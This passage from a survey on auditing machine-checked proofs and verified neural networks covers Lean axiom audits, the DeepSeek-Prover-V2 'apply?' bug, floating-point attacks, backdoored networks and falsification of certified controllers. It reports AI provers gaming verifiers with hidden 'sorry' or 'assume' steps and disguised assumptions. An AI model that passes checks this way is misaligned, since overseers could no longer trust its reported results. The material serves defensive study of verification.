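Both tools determine the axioms and the statement independently, because code in the audited file can affect the report about that file. A short macro can turn the word `theorem` into a command that does nothing, and other code can change what `#print axioms` displays. The report can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the file. In Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), on the Lean community's forum, Deming Xu ran `#print axioms` on a supposed proof of False that contained a plain `sorry`. Lean 4.18.0 listed `sorryAx`, but a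 release candidate of 4.19.0 reported no axioms.

Faster services give up some of this protection. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* compares a proof with a reference but trusts the Lean environment the proof runs in, and its documentation recommends other tools for untrusted code. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, so they need the same checks as a deliberately deceptive proof, whatever the model intended.

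### The missing theorems of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

At the end of April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. The company claimed 49 solutions on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. The next day Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used a command called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute added that the proof barely used the problem's assumptions. A separate checking service, the Kimina Lean Server, classed the first sample proof as one with a `sorry`. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI.

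`apply?` searches the library for a useful lemma while someone is writing a proof. If no lemma finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a `sorry`, so the proof should have triggered the usual warning, but it didn't. In the thread *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025), Thomas Zhu reproduced the failure in a few lines of code and traced it through Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used.

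- `apply?` inserted a "synthetic" `sorry`, a marker that Lean normally uses after it has already reported an error. In this case it had reported none.
- The proofs also mentioned a type whose level in Lean's hierarchy of types did not appear in the theorem's statement. Lean treats this as an error.
- Lean suppresses an error message that contains a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that the user has already seen the real error. The message about the type therefore never appeared.
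- The error still stopped Lean before it added the theorem to its environment, and the "declaration uses 'sorry'" warning comes at that later step.

Zhu's example built without errors or warnings, even with warnings set to count as failures, but Lean did not store the theorem. The file also passed lean4checker, which replays stored declarations through the kernel, because there was no declaration to replay. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classed this as a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug. Any later line that used the theorem failed with "unknown identifier". An autograder that Rob Lewis wrote for students detected the fault on the same version of Lean and gave the message "Declaration not found in submission".

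Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address this bug. That seems wrong, since Comparator requires each named theorem to be present with the right statement, and the autograder's similar test was enough.

The known damage was small. Rute (2025) counted at least three affected proofs, two of them PutnamBench solutions from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The third was in the validation half of miniF2F, where it changed DeepSeek's score by 0.4%, according to Zhu. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?`, which would help explain why it beat a much larger version on some problems about cardinal numbers. But if it had learned to do so reliably, we would expect far more than three cases, since `apply?` could have closed almost any goal.

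Lean 4.13.0 fixed the original form of the bug, months before anyone reported it. Zhu then found a variant that still worked, and the developers fixed that in a release candidate of 4.20.0.

A later audit, *ProofGate* by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, lists the axioms behind 438 DeepSeek proofs from miniF2F and reports that all of them pass, with no `sorry`. It doesn't mention the faulty validation proof. DeepSeek may have replaced that proof by then, or the audit may have treated a missing theorem as one that uses no axioms, and so passed it.

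### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that trusts the compiler

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows a few lines of Lean 4.33.1 with blue check marks beside them. Andrew Wiles's proof is more than a hundred pages long, and Anthropic's formal version has 13 million lines of Lean.

The short version exploits a function that extracts part of a string. If you ask for one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the extracted part is empty, while `native_decide` proves that it contains text. Any theorem follows from this contradiction, even though the kernel worked correctly.

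`#print axioms` exposes the trick. In Trail of Bits' listing, it shows a fourth axiom besides the three standard ones, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which reveals that the proof depends on the compiler. According to Axiom Math's documentation, `native_decide` used general axioms such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` up to version 4.28. Since 4.29 it has created a separate axiom for each theorem, so an audit script that searches for the old names would pass the Fermat proof. A script that permits only the three standard axioms rejects the proof under any version. Allowing every axiom whose name contains `native_decide` is also risky, because an adversary can give an invented axiom a matching name.

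Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault within about three hours of the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

Most uses of `native_decide` are harmless. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, describes running it that year on the miniF2F solutions of Kimina-Prover, another AI prover. Eleven solutions used `native_decide` and the rest passed. In the one example he discusses, the command only counted a small set. *ProofGate* reports the same eleven, out of 197. A strict audit rejects all eleven, although their theorems may well be true, and someone then has to spend time finding a slower proof that the kernel can check.

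### How often models assume what they should prove

Dafny and Verus proofs need an audit of the source code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) rejects any assumption that the model's proof adds but allows those already in the original task, since some tasks legitimately contain trusted facts. A plain text search isn't enough because it can miss disguised assumptions. The paper's examples include a line that imports `admit` under the name `shh` and a macro that hides `assume(false)`. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) guards against a model that opens a comment in one block and closes it in another, which would comment out the specification between them. When an audit finds an `assume`, the simplest test is to change it to `assert`, so the verifier must prove the fact or report a failure.

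Many benchmarks now ban these constructs, but few studies measure how often models use them. The closest measurement comes from *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to write and verify 77 classical algorithms in each of three languages. After the verifier accepted a solution, a language model judged whether it implemented the requested algorithm. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

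| Model | Language | Accepted by the verifier | Left after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 | 9 |

The judge removed 30 of the 137 accepted solutions, or about 22%. The table combines two kinds of failure that Zhao and colleagues describe: cheating with `assume` or `sorry`, and verifying a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which can be done with a sound proof. If the judge caught every cheat, at most 22% of the accepted solutions relied on assumed steps, and the true figure may be much lower. The differences between languages are also hard to interpret because some rows of the table cover very few solutions.

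Training can make assumed steps more or less common. Rewarding a model whenever the verifier accepts its proof gives it an incentive to assume the conclusion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, set the rewards to prevent this. A partial proof with no forbidden assumptions scores between 0 and 1, according to how many of the required conditions it proves, and a complete one earns 2 more. A proof with a forbidden assumption loses 3 and gets no bonus, so it scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. The penalty applies only to assumptions that the audit recognises, so a model that finds an unlisted one still collects the full reward, much as DeepSeek's model did with `apply?`.

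GasStationManager suggests including statements known to be false among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checking must have a fault. The same method can test a finished audit pipeline in minutes. The pipeline should reject a theorem that depends on a `sorry` two files away, a proof that uses a custom axiom, a `native_decide` proof, and a file from which the theorem is missing.

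### Cost and blind spots

Listing the axioms a compiled proof uses usually takes seconds. In an example from Axiom Math's documentation, checking a trivial theorem takes 160 milliseconds, and the service stops after two minutes unless the user asks for longer. Rebuilding a small project and comparing it with a reference typically takes minutes. Replaying a large library along with the proof takes longer, and heavy calculations can make a checker run out of resources. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, ran a second checker over its SafeVerify results. The second checker verified two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. It did not confirm submissions that SafeVerify had accepted for five other conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect.

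Writing a trustworthy reference statement takes more of a person's time than running the tools, and an axiom listing doesn't show whether the statement is right. The listing also wouldn't reveal a bug in the kernel, so the listing for a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture could contain only the three standard axioms.

The code that runs can also differ from the code in the proof. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute tells the compiler to use one function where the logic uses another. SafeVerify does not check for this attribute, and the attribute adds no axiom unless the proof uses compiled evaluation. The engineer in case B could therefore have a correct theorem about `step`, a matching reference and a clean listing, while a different function sends the motor its commands.

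## Replaying counterexamples on the real program or network

Replaying a counterexample means running the actual program or network on an input that may break the claim and checking whether it does. Auditing a statement and its proof doesn't involve running the code, so in case B an auditor can't tell that a function other than the certified one sends the motor its commands.

An accepted certificate claims that a property holds for every input, so one confirmed violation shows that it was wrongly accepted, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that the property holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat such a search as if it were a verifier. A tool that searches the deployed network and answers "verified" whenever it finds no violation is complete but not sound, because it accepts any false claim whose counterexample it misses.

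### From a candidate to a confirmed violation

1. Obtain a candidate input. A rival verifier may return one where the first verifier answered UNSAT. A *fuzzer* generates huge numbers of inputs, usually by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. A *gradient attack* changes a network's input step by step in whichever direction brings the output closest to a violation.
2. Convert the candidate to the number format of the deployed system, and run it on the deployed binary or inference engine with the usual settings.
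3. Check that the converted input lies inside the region that the certificate covers.
4. Check that the output violates the property, without a loose tolerance.
5. Save the exact input and output, and record the processor, graphics card, library versions, precision and batch size. Repeat the run, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time.
6. Work out which failure class the violation reveals.

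Rounding makes step 3 easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose a certificate allows each pixel to change by at most 0.1, and the candidate changes a black pixel from 0 to 0.1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. The candidate passes a 32-bit check, because the limit rounds to the same number, but fails a 64-bit check. The largest 32-bit value within the limit is about 0.099999994. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) require a candidate to pass both checks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) checks the distance in exact fractions and compares squares to avoid rounding a square root.

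A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is too large for some of Murray's counterexamples, which refute claims about regions with a radius of only 4 × 10⁻⁸. With that tolerance, the check would accept inputs more than 20 times as far from the center as the claim allows.

### Locating the error

A confirmed violation doesn't show which part of the verification failed. Evaluating the solver's formula at the same input, preferably in exact arithmetic, helps locate the error. If the input satisfies the formula, the solver was wrong to answer UNSAT. If it doesn't, the formula and the program disagree. This is an encoding error if the program violates the property under its defined semantics, and an execution gap if the violation appears only on the machine that runs it. If the formal statement is true at the input but the behaviour is still unacceptable, the statement specified the wrong property.

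Suppose the export script in case A dropped the torque cap, and a gradient search returns the state θ = 3, θ̇ = 5. At that state the network outputs a torque of −4.5 newton-metres, and V rises by 42 per unit of θ and by 1 per unit of θ̇ (invented values). In the exported formula, θ̈ = 2.8 − 40 − 180 = −217.2, so V̇ = 42 × 5 − 217.2 = −7.2, which is negative, as the certificate requires. But the real controller can deliver only −4 newton-metres, so θ̈ = −197.2 and V̇ = +12.8, which means V rises. The solver's result was correct for the exported formula, so the fault lies in the export script.

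### Rounding attacks on a complete verifier

According to Murray, Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding makes complete verifiers issue false robustness claims. A classifier is *robust* at an image if no permitted change to the pixels changes the predicted class. They attacked MIPVerify, which searches all permitted changes for the smallest margin between the predicted class's score and the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin is positive, the classifier is robust at that image. MIPVerify passes this minimization problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

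The attack has three stages:

- Dim a natural image until the verifier only just calls it robust. A further reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million must change the answer.
- Ask the same verifier for the permitted change with almost the lowest margin. It supplies one if you raise the margin it must prove until it returns a counterexample.
- Nudge the pixels of that second image at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time. Keep each nudge that lowers the margin on the real inference engine, and stop when the class flips or after 1,000 rounds.

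Jia and Rinard tested 32 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 32 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, using five PyTorch methods for computing a convolution. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases (26%), and 66 of those successes were on photographs. It succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, and in only eight that used matrix multiplication on a graphics card. Some attacks failed only because the verifier ran out of time, so the 26% reflects the search more than the number of false claims MIPVerify makes.

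The successful pairs could result from either a solver error or an execution gap. Gurobi may have rounded a slightly negative margin up, which would be a solver error, or the margin may have been truly positive and PyTorch's rounding pushed it below zero, which would be an execution gap. Evaluating the pairs in exact arithmetic would distinguish the two, but Jia and Rinard don't report doing this.

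Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying the network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is that small. Other researchers had seen MIPVerify return results that were not numbers on networks with some connections removed.

Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some accidental protection against accepting wrong certificates. CROWN, one such tool, verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones at the edge of robustness. That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard built a small network with weights they chose themselves. CROWN declared the network robust, but they found inputs that violated robustness in all five implementations.

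### Networks that recognise their machine

Szász and colleagues extend this by hiding a backdoor that depends on the machine rather than the image. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it correctly bounds the network as a function of real numbers, and *practically sound* if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce. They show that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

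The simplest backdoor computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the first sum has no exact representation and rounds back to 16,777,216. The rest of the backdoor changes the predicted class when the result is 0. The backdoored network classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

The outputs of three other networks, Order1 to Order3, depend on the order of addition. Order3 adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the huge number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues ran these networks in eight environments, combining two libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also ran ten verifier configurations on all four designs.

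| Network | Where it misbehaved | Behaviour in exact arithmetic | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, with a 32-bit trigger | 32-bit runs | Normal | 9 of 9 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | Misbehaves | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | Normal | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | None of 8 environments | Normal | 10 of 10 |

The exact-arithmetic column follows from the sums themselves. It probably explains why every verifier caught Order1, because that network is already faulty as a function of real numbers. The tenth configuration, a 32-bit version of the verifier β-CROWN, was tested on a network with a 64-bit trigger and missed that too. By the same reasoning, that network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so this miss looks like a solver error rather than an execution gap.

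These results strongly support step 5. On a graphics card with PyTorch, Order1 classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. A tester who used batches to save time would have missed the failure.

All of these networks were built to fool verifiers, so the table doesn't measure how often ordinary networks behave this way. The results matter most to someone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has passed it.

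### Certificates under floating-point execution

Murray asks the same question about *Lipschitz certification*, a method that needs less computation. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the margin can change as the input changes, so the method certifies an image whenever its margin exceeds L × ε, where ε is the permitted distance. If the margin is 0.9, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so the class can't change. L is usually an overestimate, and one might hope that this leaves enough slack to absorb rounding errors.

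The target was an earlier certifier that Murray wrote with James Tobler and Hira Taqdees Syeda. It has a machine-checked proof and computes in exact fractions, so any failure should come from the network's own rounding. The first search moved from a test image into another class, then used bisection to return to the boundary. It stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three 32-bit networks. They refute the certifier's claims, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii grew to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

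Murray then searched around ordinary test images at radii used in practice. For each certified image, a gradient attack made five attempts of 200 steps, rounding to a valid 8-bit image at every step. It found no violations on the three normally trained networks.

An adversary who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two almost cancel, and L doesn't change. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 3.21 becomes 1,000,003.1875. Subtracting the million's effect later doesn't restore the lost digits, and the output layer's sums add larger errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25%. Similar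 changes to networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss violations.

Murray's repair requires the margin to exceed L × ε + D, where D bounds how much rounding can change the margin anywhere within distance ε. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the searches refuted, and certifies nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. On the normal digit network it certifies 95.50% of images, down from 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 the rate falls much further, from 46.12% to 18.90%, but measuring the rounding with a 64-bit run raises it to 32.95%. Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

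The machine-checked proof covers the theory behind D but not the Python program that computes D. The proof also assumes standard rounding. Murray found that TensorFlow breaks this assumption in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. A larger D covers this case, but Murray has so far proved that only on paper. Anyone who deploys a certified network through TensorFlow therefore needs to know which version of D the certificate used.

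### Turning a software witness into a test

When a software verifier rejects a program, it usually supplies a *violation witness*, a record of the program's inputs and often of the branches it took. If another verifier produces a witness against an accepted program, an engineer can turn it into a test by replacing each function that reads input with a stub, a stand-in that returns the recorded values in order. The engineer then compiles the program with the usual compiler and settings, and runs it with the disputed property as an assertion.

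Suppose a Java function returns the midpoint of two integers as (lo + hi) / 2, and a verifier has proved that the midpoint is never below lo when lo ≤ hi. The rival's witness sets lo = 2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,100,000,000. Java's 32-bit integers wrap round to negative numbers above 2,147,483,647, so the sum is −194,967,296, the midpoint is −97,483,648, and the assertion fails. With unlimited integers the midpoint would be 2,050,000,000 and the property would hold, so the first verifier must have made the encoding error of modelling Java's integers as unlimited.

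If the test passes, the witness may be spurious, or it may omit an important detail, such as the order in which two threads ran. A passing test therefore does not prove that the witness was wrongly accepted.

The test's assertion should come from the original requirement. In case B, a test of `step 100 0 5` that copies the theorem's line passes because it uses the same natural-number subtraction. If the engineer converts both commands to integers before subtracting, the test gets −100 and exposes the wrong statement.

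### Fuzzing a verified compression library

In February 2026, Lean's chief architect announced in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) that the AI model Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct with little human help. The main theorem states that compressing data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura describes the size limit as a by-product of how the AI built the proof. By June, the version on Lean's website (Lean, 2026) had replaced the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

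In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (kirancodes) set another Claude agent to attack this library, lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found four crashing inputs. The post describes two bugs.

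The more serious bug is in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and adding 24 to that overflows a 64-bit number, leaving 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read the full listed size into them, which can overwrite other memory. According to kirancodes, this affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

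The other bug is in lean-zip's archive reader, which used the size written in the file without comparing it with the file's actual length. A tiny file whose recorded size was several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not hostile files. The post says that what remained after the removals was "purely the verified code", but later explains that the archive reader never had any theorems. The runtime bug is an execution gap, because the proof assumes that the runtime works. The archive bug is a case of the wrong theorem statement if the user took "verified zlib" to mean "safe on any ZIP file", but it belongs to none of the six classes if the user knew what the theorem covered. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems years earlier were also in the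 code around the proofs.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled lean-zip code itself. This is good evidence of memory safety but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the tools Gopinathan lists look for crashes and memory errors. A test would also have to compare the output with the original data to catch a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes.

Lean 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixes the overflow, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026), and Lean 4.28.1 received the same fix that day. The code that overflowed now reports an out-of-memory error, so a program that accepts sizes from untrusted sources still has to check them itself.

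### What a failed search is worth

Replaying one input usually takes milliseconds, and understanding a confirmed violation takes no expertise. Finding the input takes much longer. Jia and Rinard used only 64 images because each attack called the slow verifier many times.

Even a very large search covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, 105.8 million independent random inputs have about a 10% chance of including one. Fuzzers usually do better than random choice, but nobody can say by how much for a bug they haven't found. For a network, if each pixel of an MNIST digit may change by up to 0.1, there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ permitted 8-bit images around a single original, and Murray's gradient attack tried at most 1,000 of them. A search can also run an input that triggers a fault on a machine where the fault doesn't appear. Order3 behaved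 normally in all eight environments, so replaying every test image in each of them would have found nothing.

A failed search is more informative when there is a separate reason to expect no violation. Murray gives such a reason for the normally trained networks, whose rounding errors are tiny and where most images pass the certifier by a wide margin. Testing the search on a copy with a planted fault also helps, and Murray's altered networks make this possible. If the search can't find violations in a network built to have them, its failure to find any in the original is very little evidence that none exist.

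## Simulation and falsification of certified neural controllers

A classifier produces one output for each input, so replaying a single input can refute its certificate. A controller acts continually, and each action changes the state it responds to next. Case A, the pendulum whose certificate the solver accepted, therefore requires two tests. The first searches for a state where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0, and checking each state takes one evaluation of the formulas. The second runs the *closed loop*, meaning the pendulum and its controller together, to find a run that breaks the requirement. Engineers call a directed search for such a run *falsification*.

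The two tests can give different results. A certificate can be false even when the controller works well, because V is only one attempt to explain why the pendulum balances, and the pendulum may balance for a different reason.

### A stable pendulum with a faulty certificate

Case A illustrates this with a published pendulum certificate and follows the solver question of Chang and colleagues. Their *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints the certificate's weights. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long, and the controller applies the torque u = −23.1717θ − 6.7996θ̇. The certificate V is a network with six hidden units. The figures below are calculated from the printed numbers.

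V should be 0 at the balance point, but it is about 0.21. Subtracting 0.21 everywhere would fix this without changing V̇, but V would still not have its minimum at the balance point, because its slope there is not zero and it is slightly lower at a tilt of −0.01 radians. The condition on V̇ also fails, since V rises at θ = −0.00615 and θ̇ = 0.02, where it should fall. The angular acceleration there is almost zero, so V̇ is approximately the slope of V in the θ direction times the speed, or 0.0034 × 0.02, which is about +0.00007. Rounding in the printed weights is too small to change the sign.

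The pendulum is nevertheless stable. For small angles its motion follows θ̈ = −598θ − 184θ̇, whose solutions are sums of two terms that decay like e^(−3.3t) and e^(−181t). In a simulation started from the offending state, the pendulum would return to upright.

The solver answered its query correctly, but the query excluded the ball of radius 0.2 around the balance point and did not check whether V(0) = 0. Omitting that check also made the positivity condition easier to satisfy, because the solver searched for states where V(x) ≤ 0, while the theorem requires V(x) > V(0), and V(0) is about 0.21. If V̇ is negative between the ball and the edge of the region, a weaker guarantee still holds, namely that a pendulum starting in a level set inside the region reaches the ball.

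That level set is much smaller than the region the solver checked, which extends to radius 6. The lowest value of V on the outer circle is about 0.32, near θ = −0.1 and θ̇ = 6. A level set that stays inside the circle must have a value below this. For a pendulum released at rest, such a level set covers only tilts between about −0.56 and 0.63 radians.

Some newer designs prevent the fault at the balance point. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use candidates such as V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that never maps two different states to the same output. V is then zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any weights, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

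A property claimed to hold "by construction" is still worth checking at a few values. In *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) add the term k·log(1 + (Σ(sᵢ − sᵢ\*))²) to V, where sᵢ\* is the equilibrium value of sᵢ. They say the term guarantees that V is zero only at equilibrium, but as printed it doesn't. With an angle error of 0.1 and a speed error of −0.1, the errors add to zero and the term vanishes, so whether V is positive there depends on the trained network. Squaring each error before adding would fix this, so the printed formula may be a misprint.

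### dReal's two answers

Dawson and colleagues credit Chang's group with the first method that trained a controller and a Lyapunov certificate together. The method used dReal, a solver for formulas containing functions such as sine and tanh. For a bounded region, dReal returns either UNSAT or *δ-sat*, which means that the formula has a solution when weakened by a small tolerance δ that the user chooses.

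Suppose V is positive everywhere in the region, and let M be the largest value of V̇ outside the excluded ball. The certificate needs M < 0. The weakened question is roughly whether V̇ can reach −δ.

- If M ≥ 0, a correct run must answer δ-sat.
- If M < −δ, it must answer UNSAT.
- If M lies between −δ and 0, either answer is correct.

With δ = 0.01 and M = −0.005, dReal may therefore return a "counterexample" to a valid certificate, so one should evaluate V̇ at the returned state before accepting the counterexample. UNSAT would also be a correct answer here, so it shows only that V̇ is negative, not that it stays below −0.01.

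Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, count a δ-sat answer as neither a proof nor a refutation. Their tool has a language model propose certificates as formulas and sends whatever the solvers leave unresolved to Lean. They took systems from earlier papers, including papers that had excluded a ball around the origin, and restored the strict conditions. The tool verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, and solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved. Strict conditions can therefore be verified for many systems, though these certificates are formulas, which are usually easier to reason about than neural networks.

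An UNSAT result from dReal is exact only for the formula dReal receives. For two harder systems, a ducted fan and a multi-link robot, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the UNSAT results for those systems apply only to the relaxed conditions.

The excluded ball is another relaxation. Chang and colleagues describe disturbances inside it as physically insignificant and require its radius to be far smaller than 1. The pendulum's radius of 0.2 hardly meets that requirement. If the motor in case A ignored commands when the tilt was below 0.1 radians, the pendulum would keep falling away from upright and getting caught, without ever settling. Every inequality outside the ball could still be true.

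Lu and colleagues warn that the unchecked region can lead to "fake results deceiving the verifier" and to a controller that fails to stabilise the system. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood, and acknowledge that verification then gives at best this weaker guarantee, which they call *practical stability*. However, their definition of a certified region requires convergence, and their proof relies on an assumption their verification doesn't establish, that V decreases at every state except the origin.

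### Searching for a violation in case A

1. Write down the region that the certificate claims to cover. Draw some random states from it and test whether the solver's own region constraint includes them. Then evaluate V, its slope and the motion at the balance point.
2. Sample densely where trouble is likely: just inside the largest level set, along the outer edge of the solver's region, in its corners if it is a box, and on both sides of the excluded ball's surface. Sample inside the ball too, and record those results separately.
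3. Attack the inequalities. Start from thousands of the sampled states and follow the gradient uphill on V̇, moving any state that leaves the region back to its edge. Do the same for −V.
4. Run a falsifier on the closed loop, using the original requirement.
5. Repeat the most nearly failing runs with half the integration step, and halve it again until the result stops changing.
6. Replay them with the controller code that will run on the machine, including its torque limit, number format, sensor delay and update rate.

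The published pendulum shows why step 2 includes the outer edge. At θ = 2.15 and θ̇ = −5.6, V̇ is about −0.05. This is the sum of −1.14 from the changing angle and +1.09 from the changing speed, so a 5% error in either term could reverse the sign.

A violation found in step 3 can disprove the solver's answer without disproving the stability guarantee. The UNSAT answer in case A means that the inequalities hold throughout the disc, so a violation at θ = 5 proves it wrong. But if that state lies outside the largest level set, the stability guarantee never covered it. Yang and colleagues build this distinction into their attack by scoring each state by the smaller of two numbers. The first is the size of the violation, counting both a failure of V to fall fast enough and a next state that leaves the box. The second is ρ − V, which is positive only inside the level set V < ρ. A positive score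 therefore means a violation inside the level set, where the guarantee applies.

For a six-dimensional quadrotor, the attack always found counterexamples when V was required to fall throughout the box. After the requirement was limited to the inside of the level set, the verifier certified the trained controller in 1.1 hours.

### Measuring how close a run comes to failing

A falsifier needs a score to compare how close different runs came to failure. It computes this score, the *robustness* ρ, from a formula in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "eventually". ρ is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size measures the margin. For the statement |θ| ≤ a at one instant, ρ is a − |θ|. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.

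Suppose the pendulum must never lean more than 0.52 radians and must stay within 0.2 radians from 1.2 seconds onwards. Over a run of 1.5 seconds, the robustness is

ρ = min( min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.5 of (0.52 − |θ(t)|), min over 1.2 ≤ t ≤ 1.5 of (0.2 − |θ(t)|) ).

Here is an invented run, released at rest from 0.17 radians:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
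| θ | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.52 − \|θ\| | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 − \|θ\| | | | | | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The lean limit leaves a margin of 0.11 and the settling limit leaves 0.02, so ρ is the smaller margin, 0.02. The falsifier tries other starting angles, moving towards lower values of ρ. If a release from −0.16 leaves the pendulum at −0.21 after 1.2 seconds, ρ is −0.01 and the search has found a violation.

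The score can miss violations between samples. The table has no entry between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, when the pendulum might briefly lean further than 0.41 radians. If a formula mixes radians with metres per second, the quantity with the smaller numbers can dominate the minimum, so engineers usually scale each margin first. No finite run can violate "the pendulum eventually converges", because it might converge later, so the falsifier needs a deadline or a set that the state must never leave. A level set works well because no trajectory leaves it if the certificate is valid.

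### Integration steps and the deployed controller

A simulator advances time in small steps, and the step size can create a false violation or hide a real one. In the simplest method, Euler's, the simulator multiplies each rate of change by the step and adds the result to the state. A 20-millisecond step multiplies the fast term of the published pendulum by 1 − 181 × 0.02, or about −2.6, each time. The term alternates in sign and grows until the simulated pendulum diverges, although the real solution decays. Any step below about 11 milliseconds removes this false alarm.

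A digital controller can cause the same divergence in the physical system. If the controller reads the sensors every 20 milliseconds and holds its torque in between, the fast term again grows about 2.6-fold per update, however finely the simulator computes the motion. This is an execution gap, because the certificate assumes that the torque responds instantly. Step 6 can expose such wrong assumptions about the controller, whereas the finer time step in step 5 exposes simulator errors.

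Re-checks should also cover torque limits. Yang and colleagues say that Chang's group limited the pendulum's torque to 8.15·mgℓ, which is about 6 newton-metres here. But the printed controller is a linear formula with no limit, and at a tilt of 0.6 radians it outputs 13.9 newton-metres. If the solver received the formula without the limit, the certificate applies to a stronger motor than the machine has. The limited motor would probably still right the pendulum from that tilt, but proving this would require a new certificate.

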